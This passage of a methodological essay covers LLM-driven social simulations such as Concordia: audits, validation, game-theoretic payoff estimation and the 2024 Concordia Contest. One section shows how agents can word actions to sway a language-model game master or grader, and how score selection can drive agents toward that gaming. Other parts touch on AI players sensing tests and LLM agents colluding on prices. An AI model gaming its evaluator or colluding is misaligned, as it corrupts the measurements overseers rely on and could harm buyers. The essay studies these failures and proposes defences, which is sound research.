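Suppose the only thing left open is whether the inspector is lax or strict, and Ben cheats at these invented rates:

| Inspector | Ben cheats with a \$1,000 fine | Ben cheats with a \$10,000 fine |
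|---|---|---|
| Lax | 70% | 60% |
| Strict | 30% | 20% |

With either inspector, the higher fine reduces cheating by 10 percentage points. But if the game master makes the inspector strict in 30% of runs with the low fine and in 80% with the high one, Ben cheats in 58% of runs with the low fine and in 28% with the high one. Of the observed 30-point drop, 20 points come from the change in inspectors. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if the model infers from a high fine that everyone in the village cheats.

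### Cleaner interventions

One remedy is to describe more of the background. In a factorial design, the researcher would run all four combinations of fine and inspector in the table and compare the two fines separately for each inspector. This would also show whether the fine matters more with one inspector than the other.

Each added detail can change behaviour because the model may give it too much weight. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a much sharper rule than real shoppers follow. In another test, as they added more traits to the customer descriptions, the predictions became more accurate at first and then less accurate.

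Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. This improved predictions for every model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Training the model on human answers and describing the experiment during both training and testing reduced the error to 0.113.

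In their new prompt, they also told the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert instead of playing the customer, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from describing the experiment. In the fishery, the researcher could tell the game master that the amount of the fine is random and gives no information about the inspector. Telling Ben's player this would be riskier if that player is the AI system under study, because it would reveal that the player is in an experiment.

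The researcher can hold much of the past constant by simulating two seasons, saving the result and starting both conditions from copies of it. Ana and Ben then have the same memories in both conditions, and the inspector has the same record, until the village announces the new fine. Users could do this with the simulation builder's automatic checkpoints, which let them resume a run. A single history describes only one village, so the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with many histories. The models may still draw different conclusions from the fine after the announcement.

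For the game master, the cleanest change is to a variable stored in code, such as the fine. The code also determines at random whether the inspector catches Ben and, if so, deducts the money. The game master never sees the amount, so the amount cannot lead it to make the inspector stricter, which would change the facts of the village. Ben's player still has to be told the fine and may infer that the authorities have become serious. Real people might think the same, so this can be part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

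Researchers can check an edit with the method Gui and Toubia used to expose the problem. They give the game master each version of the prompt in a separate call and ask it to fill in details such as how often the inspector visits the quay. If those details change with the fine, the edit has changed more than the fine. Even when an edit changes only the fine, the simulated response may not resemble a real one, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the performance of such synthetic experiments in realistic settings an important open question.

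### Matching claims to audits

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it. An exploratory claim, such as "Ben might try to bribe the inspector", needs evidence that the result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. If researchers claim that the quota fails because the inspector is corruptible, they should also vary the players' memory, the order of turns and other parts of the design. Advice to raise the real fine would need the most thorough audit, because a mistake could harm people.

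The TRAILS audit scheme lists 13 kinds of change. Five alter how the prompts present the same simulation, and eight alter the simulation itself. The examples below apply these changes to the fishery.

| What changes | TRAILS dimension | Example in the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Format | Ben's persona as a paragraph or a list |
| Presentation | Order and placement of instructions | The quota before or after his personality |
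| Presentation | Wording | "Quota" or "agreed limit" |
| Presentation | Presentation of context | Past landings as a table or a story |
| Presentation | Sequence of interactions | Whose offer appears first in the prompt |
| Design | Language model | Another model or temperature |
| Design | Agent specification | A poorer or more cautious Ben |
| Design | Internal state and reasoning | Whether Ben plans before acting |
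| Design | Memory | Two seasons or ten |
| Design | Interaction rules | Taking turns or acting at the same time |
| Design | Intervention | When the new fine starts |
| Design | Environment | Whether the ledger is public |
| Design | Population | Two fishers or twenty |

A game master has its own model, instructions and memory, so researchers would need to vary these separately from the players'.

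The scheme comes with an Audit Card. Researchers first state their claim, choose the changes to test and decide which matter to the claim. They then register the changes and the criteria for what must stay the same, report the results and limit the claim accordingly. If the quota holds only when Ana and Ben act at the same time, the claim is limited to that situation, which could exist in a real fishery. If the quota holds only when Ben's persona is written as a paragraph, the result depends on the implementation. The card also has verdicts for robust and inconclusive results.

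A full audit with two versions of each of the 13 dimensions would take $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ set-ups, or 245,760 simulations at 30 runs each. Changing one dimension at a time takes only 14 set-ups and 420 runs, but misses effects that appear only in combination. A fractional factorial design, which tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, could estimate the average effect of each dimension with 16 set-ups and 480 runs, provided the effect of each dimension hardly depends on the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma results are a reason not to rely on this assumption, since the effect of persona layout was about ten times as large for GPT-5.2 as for DeepSeek V3.2. Researchers should at least test each important change of wording with several models.

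### The dispute over validation

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that better audits would be enough. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Even studies that compared their results with real data often checked features that their conclusions didn't depend on. For example, a social media simulation might reproduce the style of real posts, even though its conclusions depend on the timing of users' reactions to one another.

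Larooij and Törnberg also question what these simulations are for. An agent-based model can be useful because it matches a real system closely, or because it is simple enough to explain how a pattern arises. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, a few simple rules produce separate neighbourhoods, and it is easy to see why. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model simulations are hard to match to real data and too opaque to explain much. But they see a possible role for these simulations in studying how stories and shared beliefs affect society, which conventional models handle poorly.

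Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They list five problems they consider solvable: too little variety, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like results from non-human mechanisms, and poor generalization to new situations. In one number game, for example, language models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied more and had a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues think researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

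Their strongest evidence comes from predictions about individual people. In one study, researchers gave language models interviews with 1,052 Americans. The models predicted these people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. In another study, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments. Gui and Toubia report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and the measured effects, but add that it systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

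The two sides partly discuss different things. Anthis and colleagues mainly defend simulated research subjects, while Larooij and Törnberg considered only studies in which agents affect one another. A model could predict Ana's and Ben's survey answers well and still mispredict ten seasons in which each reacts to the other. The amplification in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes this a serious possibility, so evidence about individuals is not enough to judge a simulated society.

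*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) accepts such simulations, but only under strict methodological limits. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) asks for evidence at several levels, from the agents and mechanisms to the overall outcomes. Some newer work has begun to respond to these demands, such as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which combines established methods for validating simulations with extra checks on the coherence of its language-model actors.

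Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that no amount of sensitivity analysis can replace a test of generalization. The inspector might take bribes far too readily under every wording and with every language model, so the result would pass a robustness audit and still be wrong. To find the error, researchers would have to finalize the simulation before making predictions, use it to predict what happens in a fishery whose records were not used to build it, and compare the prediction with those records. For AI agents, they could predict how a group will behave in a small, closely supervised deployment, and then run that deployment.

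## Whether players can talk the game master into the outcomes they want

Rewording a prompt can change a simulation's results by accident, but players can also deliberately word their actions to their advantage, because they write part of the game master's prompt. Under equation (3), the language model samples the event statement based on a prompt that contains the attempted action word for word. Anything else Ben writes about the world in his action is therefore also in the prompt used to determine whether he succeeds.

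### Two ways to write the same offer

Suppose Ben wants to land 15 tonnes off the record. His player could write either of these sentences:

- "Ben offers to repair the inspector's boat if he can land 15 tonnes tonight without an entry in the ledger."
- "Ben lands 15 tonnes tonight without an entry in the ledger, since the inspector has accepted his offer to repair the boat."

Ben intends to make the same offer in both sentences, but the second also includes the inspector's answer. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, and a refusal would contradict the prompt. If the inspector agreed in 30% of runs after the first sentence and 70% after the second (invented figures), the expected stock next season would be 86.9 tonnes with the second sentence, compared with 94.4 with the first.

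A player can talk the game master into an outcome without meaning to. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) give "Alex makes breakfast" as an example of what an agent intends to do, but the sentence describes Alex succeeding. The game master has to read every such sentence as an attempt. A player can also describe only an attempt and argue that it should work.

Let $s$ be the state of the world, $u$ the intended act, and $w$ and $w'$ two ways of wording it. A game master that ignores mere wording satisfies

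$$P(\text{outcome} \mid s, u, w) = P(\text{outcome} \mid s, u, w').$$

Equation (3) does not enforce this. A precondition in code can reject a catch too big for Ben's boat, but it cannot determine whether the inspector would have said yes.

### Persuading the inspector or the game master

Some of Ben's words should affect the outcome. If he makes his offer politely, the inspector hears that and may be more willing to accept. Persuading another character is part of the game, and researchers often want to study it. But if his words influence the game master, they change the game itself, because the same act now has different consequences.

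One can tell the two apart by asking who in the fishery could perceive the words. The inspector can hear an offer, but nobody on the quay can hear a clause stating that he has accepted it. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the game master responsible for everything that the players' voluntary actions do not directly determine. By that standard, Ben controls what he says and does, but not how the inspector answers.

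Ana has her own prompt, so Ben can influence her only through what she observes. The inspector is harder to separate from the arbiter, because the game master both speaks for him and decides what happens, possibly in a single call to the language model. In version 2 of Concordia, a designer could make the inspector a separate entity who receives only Ben's spoken words and sends back an answer. He might still accept bribes far more readily than a real inspector would, but researchers could measure that error by making people the same offer.

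Words can also create social facts. Vezhnevets and colleagues draw on theories of social construction, in which people change norms and institutions by acting together. If Ben announces that the quota no longer counts and Ana stops keeping to it, the quota has ended. But his announcement takes effect only if Ana acts on it, so the game master should not make it true just because he wrote it.

Some games, such as the wargame that Epstein re-adjudicated, deliberately let players argue with the arbiter. A Dramatist may also be happy for a player to win with a good line. For an Evaluationist, it is a problem if players can persuade the game master, unless the real system would also use a language model as its inspector. In that case, the simulation should test, among other things, whether agents can persuade the inspector.

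### What the score measures

Suppose a player's score is $S = C + E$. Here $C$ is the score it would get from a game master that ignored wording, and $E$ is what it gains by influencing the arbiter. If $C$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, with standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_E$, the share of a high scorer's lead that comes from $C$ is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

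With standard deviations of 10 points for $C$ and 5 for $E$, this share is 80%. If developers then copy the best strategies until the standard deviation of $C$ is also 5 points, it falls to 50%. The more similar the candidates are in cooperation or strategy, the more the ranking depends on how well they influence the game master.

Players selected for their scores will drift towards talking the game master into the outcomes they want, even if nobody intends it, because training and developers who try out different prompts both keep whatever scores well. In the Concordia Contest, participants made 878 submission attempts and received feedback on their agents' performance during the development phase. Smith and colleagues report that several participants scored much higher in that phase than in the final evaluation, which may mean that their agents had overfitted to particular scenarios.

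New scenarios can expose that kind of overfitting, but they are less likely to expose an agent that has learned to influence the game master, because that skill could carry over to any scenario where the same language model makes the rulings.

Learned world models have a similar weakness. These are neural networks that predict how an environment will respond, so that an agent can practise without acting in the real environment. An agent that searches for high reward will favour actions whose results the model overestimates, and it may then fail in the real environment. The longer the agent searches, the more likely it is to find such errors. A player in a language-model world can write any sentence on any turn, whereas an agent in a physical simulator may have to reach an unusual position before it can exploit an error.

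### Judges and narrators under pressure

Much of the relevant evidence comes from language models that grade answers. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive text to solutions of maths problems and measured how the scores changed. Persuasion cannot make a wrong solution correct, so the test can separate its effect from the quality of the solution. Across six sets of problems, all 14 models tested as judges were susceptible and often inflated the scores of incorrect solutions. Even GPT-4o, the most robust, gave scores up to 4.2% higher.

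That is a small effect, but selection could still exploit one of similar size in a game master. Suppose wording raised a player's chance of success from 50% to 52.1% on each of 20 independent rulings per run. The player would gain an average of 0.42 successes per run, while the standard deviation from chance alone would be about 2.2. Nobody would notice the gain in a single trace, but averaged over 1,000 runs it would be about six times its standard error. A training process could therefore easily reinforce the wording that produced it.

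The effect on a game master could be larger or smaller than on a maths judge. A maths judge can check the solution, but no calculation shows whether the inspector would accept Ben's offer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models that decide hard legal questions, which also lack a known right answer. To identify undue influence without one, it examines whether legal content or rhetorical form has more effect, and compares the models' decisions with human experts' assessments of how strong the arguments are. Researchers could similarly ask wargamers to rate players' plans.

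Ma and colleagues' film-plot benchmark is closer to a game master's job. Its adversarial player tries, for example, to rush the plot or act on evidence it does not have. With GPT-4o mini as narrator, runs with a cooperative player lasted about twice as long as runs with the adversarial one, so the rates per turn are more informative than the percentages of runs.

| Conflicts in the narration | Adversarial player | Cooperative player |
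|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke an established fact | 60% | 56% |
| Runs that broke one of the plot's rules | 26% | 9% |
| Broken facts per 100 turns | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Broken plot rules per 100 turns | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The narrator contradicted facts about twice as often per turn with the adversarial player, and broke plot rules about six times as often. Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models tend to accept a player's conflicting claims because they prioritise seeming helpful over staying consistent. An adversarial player also creates harder situations, where even a narrator that never accepted such claims would probably make more mistakes.

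Narrators also made the opposite error. In one case, a player identified a suspect, and the narrator then claimed the suspect had never been at the scene. A designer who tells a game master to resist players' claims may therefore get one that overrules what players have actually done.

### Evidence from Concordia

Few experiments have tested game masters directly. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) used Concordia with GPT-4o mini to run 200 short scenes, each ending in a remark that the listener could take literally or not. The players chose their actions from four options. The game master then wrote an event statement and decided how the event affected each player. GPT-4o mini also rated how well these effects fitted the scene, and two annotators checked its ratings. The highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5.

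In some cases the game master seemed to rely only on the most recent text, and lost a belief that was in its earlier notes. This could make a game master easier to influence, since equation (3) places the player's attempt after the description of the world. But the players chose from fixed options and could not try different wordings, so the study did not test this.

The Concordia Contest results show that persuasion mattered, but not who was persuaded. Smith and colleagues inferred each agent's abilities from its scores and from labels the designers gave the scenarios before the contest. Persuasion was a label for four of the five types of scenario, and it was the main ability that separated the top agents from a baseline agent. Because the game master determined events and computed the scores, an agent could have looked like a strong persuader by convincing its partners or by influencing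 the game master. The published results do not show that any agent influenced the game master.

None of these studies described the same act to a game master in different words and compared its rulings. Players can plausibly influence a game master through wording, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Keeping the player's prose out of the ruling

The simplest protection is to have players make the decisive choice from a fixed list. Ben and Ana can talk freely, but each then picks a catch from the list, and code applies the result. Ben can still talk Ana into a smaller catch, but he cannot gain fish by describing his own catch well. One of the contest's scenarios, a reality show, has a similar structure, with phases for discussing strategy and phases in which contestants commit to a decision.

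A menu rules out moves that nobody listed. Players can also see from it which decisions count, which may make an AI system more suspicious that it is in a test. And a menu protects only the final choice. If the game master narrates the conversation beforehand, Ben's prose can still affect what Ana hears.

A designer who wants to keep free text can separate intention from effect before the ruling. One call to a language model sorts Ben's sentence into parts:

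| Part of the attempt | Entry for Ben's second sentence | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What Ben does | Offers a repair and tries to land 15 tonnes | Goes to the game master |
| Whom he addresses | The inspector | Goes to the game master |
| What he says aloud | His offer to repair the boat | Goes to the inspector |
| What he claims has happened | The inspector accepted | Stays out of the ruling |

The sorting model still reads Ben's prose, so he may be able to influence it too. But its task is narrower than the game master's, and a person can check its entries against the original sentence. The last row needs care because a player can make a false claim as a move in the game. If Ben tells Ana that the inspector has agreed, the claim belongs with the words he says aloud.

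For stronger protection, the game master can rule on the sorted entries without seeing the original sentence. The ruling then depends on how accurately the entries summarize that sentence. In one of Lombardi and Lenci's scenes, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" This is normally a request, but it may be a real question if both people know that the handle is broken. If the entries record the wrong meaning, they change the player's action before the game master rules on it.

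Ma and colleagues' test of a memory system suggests that this drawback can be large. When the narrator relied on summaries of earlier events, it failed to respond properly to the player in 38% of runs, up from 13%, and the failure rate per turn roughly doubled.

A blind ruling can also penalise good planning. Waiting until the harbour is empty should improve Ben's chances, so a summary that leaves this out treats him unfairly, though calling his plan brilliant should make no difference. Someone has to separate the details that change the situation from those that only embellish it, and many sentences contain both.

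### A paraphrase test

Researchers can measure the influence of wording whichever design they choose. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommended in 2023 that modellers vary details and ways of asking questions, to show that factors that should not matter don't affect the results. A paraphrase test does this for attempted actions. The researcher saves the simulation just before Ben's turn, submits several wordings of his offer from that state, and counts how often the inspector agrees.

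| Version of the offer | What differs from the plain version | Rate at which the inspector should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | Reference rate |
| Claims success | The text says that the inspector has agreed | Same |
| Padded | The text adds details that have no bearing on the offer | Same |
| Different player | Ana makes the offer, with the same record as Ben | Same |
| Better offer | Ben also offers a new engine | Probably higher |

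The last version is a control, because a game master whose inspector always refuses would treat every paraphrase alike but would also ignore a real improvement in the offer. The version with Ana checks for favouritism. The legal study also tests its judges for this, and the judge in *CriticaLLM* favoured a male character. People who have not seen the rulings should confirm that the paraphrases describe the same act. Ben's spoken words should stay the same in every paraphrase, because the inspector may reasonably react to them.

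With 200 rulings per version and acceptance rates near 50%, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the invented gap between 30% and 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference, a researcher needs about 2,450 rulings per version. Generating that many single rulings takes much less computation than running the whole simulation that many times.

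The researcher's own paraphrases may not include the wording that a trained player has discovered. A second version of the test therefore uses recorded actions that high-scoring players attempted. Someone rewrites these actions in plain language, and the game master rules on both versions from the same saved states. Suppose one agent succeeds in 62% of its original attempts but only 50% of the rewritten ones, while a rival goes from 55% to 54%. The first agent ranks higher only because of its wording, provided the rewriting did not also remove sensible parts of its plans, which the researcher has to check.

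## What simulated outcomes say about strategic behaviour

Suppose Ben's agent cheats in 40 of 100 runs, and a paraphrase test has ruled out any effect of the agent's wording on the game master. The researcher then knows how one language model behaves with one prompt in this fishery. But if cheating is profitable, whoever deploys Ben's agent will want one that cheats more often, and Ana's side will respond with a different agent. To predict which agents the two sides will end up using, the researcher has to know what each agent design would earn against each of the others.

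Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates payoffs from simulation runs. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of work with the method, mostly on auctions, financial markets and games such as poker. The method needs only a simulator, not the formula or table of payoffs that ordinary game theory starts from. It therefore suits a world run by a game master, whose transition rule researchers can sample but cannot write down.

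### From runs to a payoff table

A strategy here is a complete agent design, including its prompt, its components and its language model. The analysis has five steps:

1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Run every combination of strategies many times.
3. Average each player's payoff for each combination. The resulting table is the empirical game.
4. Solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can earn more by changing strategy alone.
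5. Look for a new strategy that earns more against this solution. If there is one, add it to the table and repeat.

Suppose one design for the fishery keeps the quota and the other cheats, and the runs give these average payoffs per season (invented numbers):

| A player's payoff | Other player keeps the quota | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the quota | 100 | 60 |
| Cheats | 140 | 40 |

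If both keep the quota, either could gain 40 by cheating alone. If both cheat, either could gain 20 by returning to the quota. Neither situation is stable. To find a stable mixture, let $p$ be the probability that the other player keeps the quota. The two designs earn the same when

$$100p + 60(1-p) = 140p + 40(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. In this symmetric equilibrium, each player keeps the quota one time in three and earns 73.3 on average, although both would earn 100 if both kept it. Nobody has to toss a coin for this to happen. The same figure describes a market in which a third of the deployed agents have the first design. The table also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one player always cheats and the other puts up with it, and the analysis does not determine which of the three will occur.

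Wellman and colleagues measure how far any other situation is from equilibrium by its regret, the most that a player could gain by switching alone:

$$\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \Big[ \max_{s'} u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ lists everyone's strategies, $\sigma_{-i}$ lists those of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. The regret is 40 when both keep the quota, 20 when both cheat and zero in equilibrium.

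### How many runs the table needs

Single runs vary, so every number in the table has a sampling error. With 30 runs per cell and a standard deviation of 60 points, the standard error of a difference between two cells is

$$60\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{30}} \approx 15.5.$$

The gap of 40 is 2.6 standard errors, but the gap of 20 is only 1.3. In about 10% of such studies, chance alone would reverse the smaller gap. Cheating would then seem to be the better choice whatever the other player does, and the researcher would report that everyone cheats. Wellman and colleagues call such a false result a spurious equilibrium. Even without a reversal, the estimated share of agents that keep the quota would be 10% instead of 33% if the smaller gap came out one standard error too low, and 47% if it came out one standard error too high. With 120 runs per cell, the gap of 20 would also be 2.6 standard errors.

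A stricter approach guarantees that every payoff in the table is close to its true value at the same time. Let $c$ be the range over which a payoff can vary between runs, $|\Gamma|$ the number of payoffs to estimate and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. The number of runs per combination that ensures an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$m \geq \frac{c^2 \ln(2|\Gamma|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

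For the fishery, an error below 10 points would preserve the sign of both gaps. With four payoffs, a range of 300 points and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula requires about 2,280 runs per combination. A sharper bound that also uses the variance requires about 470 runs.

These bounds are conservative. In a small auction that Wellman and colleagues could solve exactly, 20 runs per combination only guaranteed errors below 5.63 points, but the equilibrium from those runs had a true regret of 0.01. Researchers can get a more realistic estimate by bootstrapping. They draw runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, build a new table and calculate the original solution's regret in it. Repeating this gives a distribution of regrets. In the auction example, the regret was below 0.72 with 95% confidence.

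Correcting for known sources of luck can also reduce the number of runs needed. If code decides whether a storm hits the fishery, the researcher knows how often storms should occur and can adjust a design's average results if it happened to face too many. In a study of computer manufacturers competing for parts, a similar correction for customer demand cut the simulation needed by up to half.

The number of combinations is a bigger problem. If $n$ players choose among $k$ designs and it does not matter who uses which, there are $\binom{n+k-1}{n}$ different combinations. Two fishers choosing between two designs have three possible combinations, while ten fishers choosing among five have 1,001. At 30 runs per combination, the larger case takes about 30,000 simulations.

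### Searching for a better strategy

An equilibrium of the table is stable only against the designs in the table. A third design, such as one that bribes the inspector, might earn more than either of the first two. The equilibrium would no longer be stable if that design earned more than 73.3 points against opponents that keep the quota a third of the time.

The double oracle method automates this search. It solves the current table, finds the best reply to the solution, adds that reply to the table and repeats. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalise the method by training new strategies with reinforcement learning and by allowing targets other than the current equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues warn that adding strategies may not bring the solution steadily closer to a real equilibrium. In one of their examples, a game with four strategies, the regret rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as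 strategies are added and falls to zero only when the last one is added.

The search can't be complete when players write free text. A researcher can report that none of 50 other prompts gained more than 5 points, but can't rule out that an untested prompt would.

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to conversations. They treated a dialogue as a game tree in which a player's move is an instruction from a short list, such as "use a submissive tone". The language model then writes a message following that instruction. Because the message is random, they treated it as a chance event, like a card drawn from a shuffled deck. At the end, another language model reads the dialogue and assigns the payoffs. The researchers used two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model, to schedule meetings, trade fruit and debate.

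This makes dialogue small enough for ordinary game-solving software, but it depends on messages following their instructions and on the model assigning the right payoffs. The researchers tested these separately. In debates, a separate classifier recognised the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 messages, compared with about 33 expected from guessing. For trades and meetings, the researchers generated 1,000 random scenarios for each of three types of outcome, such as a valid deal or a rejected one, and compared the model's payoffs with the correct ones. The larger PaLM 2 model's average error was often below 10% of the payoff range. These test dialogues followed a clear two-message template, so the error may be larger in a long and ambiguous negotiation.

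The solver's advice helped on average. The table below covers 200 generated games of each type. The first column shows how much a player gained by following the advice when the other player did not. The second shows how much a player could still gain by abandoning the advice when both were following it.

| Type of game | Gain from following the advice | Remaining gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
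| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Gemp and colleagues also used PSRO to find new tones for trading fruit. The initial list was "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and "submissive" was the most common choice in equilibrium. The search then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", each of which did well against the previous solution.

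In the debates, the payoff is a language model's verdict on who argued better. An equilibrium therefore describes which styles of argument the model favours, and those styles may not persuade people.

### How a biased ruling changes the equilibrium

Even if players cannot influence the game master, its own biases can change which strategies score well. Suppose a lone cheat earns 150 points but loses 100 of them if the inspector finds out. At a detection rate $d$, a lone cheat earns $150 - 100d$ points on average. The true rate is 10%, which gives the 140 points in the first table. If the game master is biased towards stories in which secrets come out, and exposes 60% of lone cheats, they earn only 90 points on average.

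Keeping the quota is now better whatever the other player does, since it pays 100 rather than 90 against a player who keeps it and 60 rather than 40 against one who cheats. The predicted share of agents that cheat falls from two thirds to zero. With the other payoffs held constant, the share that keep the quota in the symmetric equilibrium rises gradually with $d$, following $20/(70 - 100d)$, until it reaches 100%.

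| Detection rate | Lone cheat's average payoff | Share that keeps the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 29% |
| 10% | 140 | 33% |
| 30% | 120 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 100% |
| 60% | 90 | 100% |

More runs make the mistake more convincing. With 1,000 runs per cell, the standard error of a difference falls to 2.7 points, so the false 10-point advantage for keeping the quota is 3.7 standard errors. Bootstrapping doesn't help either, because it resamples the same biased runs. A safety researcher could become confident that profit-seeking agents need no further inspection.

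In general, if every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated table has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ in the true game. Here one payoff is wrong by 50 points, so the bound is 100, which is the entire range from 40 to 140 and too loose to be useful. The actual regret of "everyone keeps the quota" is 40.

A Concordia experiment roughly illustrates how much the game master can affect simulated outcomes. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, simulated societies in which agents could build houses, trade them or trade their building skills under different systems of government. Agents seemed to build the most houses under the most collectivist system when the game master was equality-focused, and under the most libertarian system when it was productivity-focused. A researcher who used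 only one of these game masters would therefore have recommended the opposite system from a researcher who used only the other. The experiment deliberately varied the game master's values, with the game master acting as a central planner, and Dizaji describes the work as exploratory. The study also did not test whether any agent could gain by behaving differently.

In the fishery example, the researcher can solve the table again for every plausible detection rate. Some agents cheat in equilibrium at any rate below 50%. That conclusion is more useful than a precise share of cheaters based on one uncertain detection rate.

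### When people choose which model plays for them

The assumption that a language model works out an equilibrium and then plays it is doubtful. It is more plausible that the people who choose the models reach an equilibrium, because they can compare results and switch. Researchers therefore study a metagame, in which each player's only move is to pick an agent to play the actual game.

Gemp and colleagues used a metagame to test a small network that had learned to imitate their solver's advice. At equilibrium, players chose the version with the network over the plain language model about 76% of the time in the fruit trades, but only about 44% of the time in meeting scheduling. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas, also includes payoff tables for games in which each player selects the language model that will play for it. It compares the payoffs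 with those of full cooperation and of the original game's Nash equilibrium.

The clearest recent example is *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which estimated the payoffs for six pricing strategies based on language models, with 40 runs for each pairing. A competitive market would give each seller 0.22, and a monopoly would give 0.34. In the published table, two of the strategies are best replies to each other, which makes the pairing an equilibrium, and earn 0.31 each, three quarters of the way from competition to monopoly. Other pairings that earn 0.23 each are also equilibria, at least to two decimal places. Sellers who chose strategies purely for profit could therefore end up with near-cartel or near-competitive prices, depending on where they started. Several best replies depend on payoff differences of 0.01, which could be due to chance.

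The researchers in that study could recognise collusion because they knew the competitive and monopoly payoffs. In a free-text fishery, a researcher would need a similar reference point, such as the catch that maximises the two fishers' combined income.

A metagame may also have fewer independent players than it appears to. If one company's model advises both Ana and Ben, it does not have to treat them as rivals. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses populations in which a few language models each guide many players. If each model guides players in only one role, such as buyers but not sellers, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. If a model guides players in both roles, some of those players meet each other, and the outcomes can differ.

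In Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Suppose one model guides a share $p$ of the players in each role and pairs form at random. If all its players cooperate, they earn at least $3p$ on average, even if everyone else defects. If they all defect, they earn at most $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$, even if everyone else cooperates. Once $p$ exceeds $5/7$, or about 71%, the model's players therefore do better by all cooperating than by all defecting, whatever the others do. A payoff table that treats every player as independent would still predict defection. The same logic could lead a dominant model to have sellers collude on prices, which would harm buyers.

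All these analyses assume that agents respond to payoffs, and researchers can check this by scaling the payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, and also ran versions with every payoff multiplied by the same factor. Multiplying by 0.1 leaves the equilibrium unchanged. If it changes how often a language model cooperates, something other than the strategic incentives is affecting the model's choices, and predictions based only on the payoff table will be unreliable.

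### The 2024 Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, is the largest public comparison of agent designs under a language-model game master that this literature offers in detail. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Smith and colleagues describe five environments:

- Reality Show: contestants play a series of small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
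- Pub Coordination: friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, though pubs may close unexpectedly.
- Haggling: fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- State Formation: two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance, and their elders have to win over the villagers.

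Every agent used the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with a limit on calls per step. Teams could change only the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions used to prompt the model. This kept wealthier teams from buying a better model and meant the contest compared agent designs.

Agents played in two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the submitted agent and the rest followed a background strategy written by the organisers. In visitor mode, the submitted agent was in the minority. In a fishing village of ten, for example, resident mode might test whether nine copies of an agent can keep to a quota when one outsider cheats, and visitor mode might test whether a single copy fits in with nine strangers. This resembles the search for a profitable deviation, but takes far fewer runs than filling in a full table of combinations.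 For 25 agent designs, a full table would need 325 combinations for a two-player game and 118,755 for a five-player game.

The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. A language-model reward model scored each agent on the outcomes that the game master had written, so each score depended on the judgements of two language models as well as the agent's actions. The scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.426. The average varied greatly between scenarios and was close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well as it or significantly worse.

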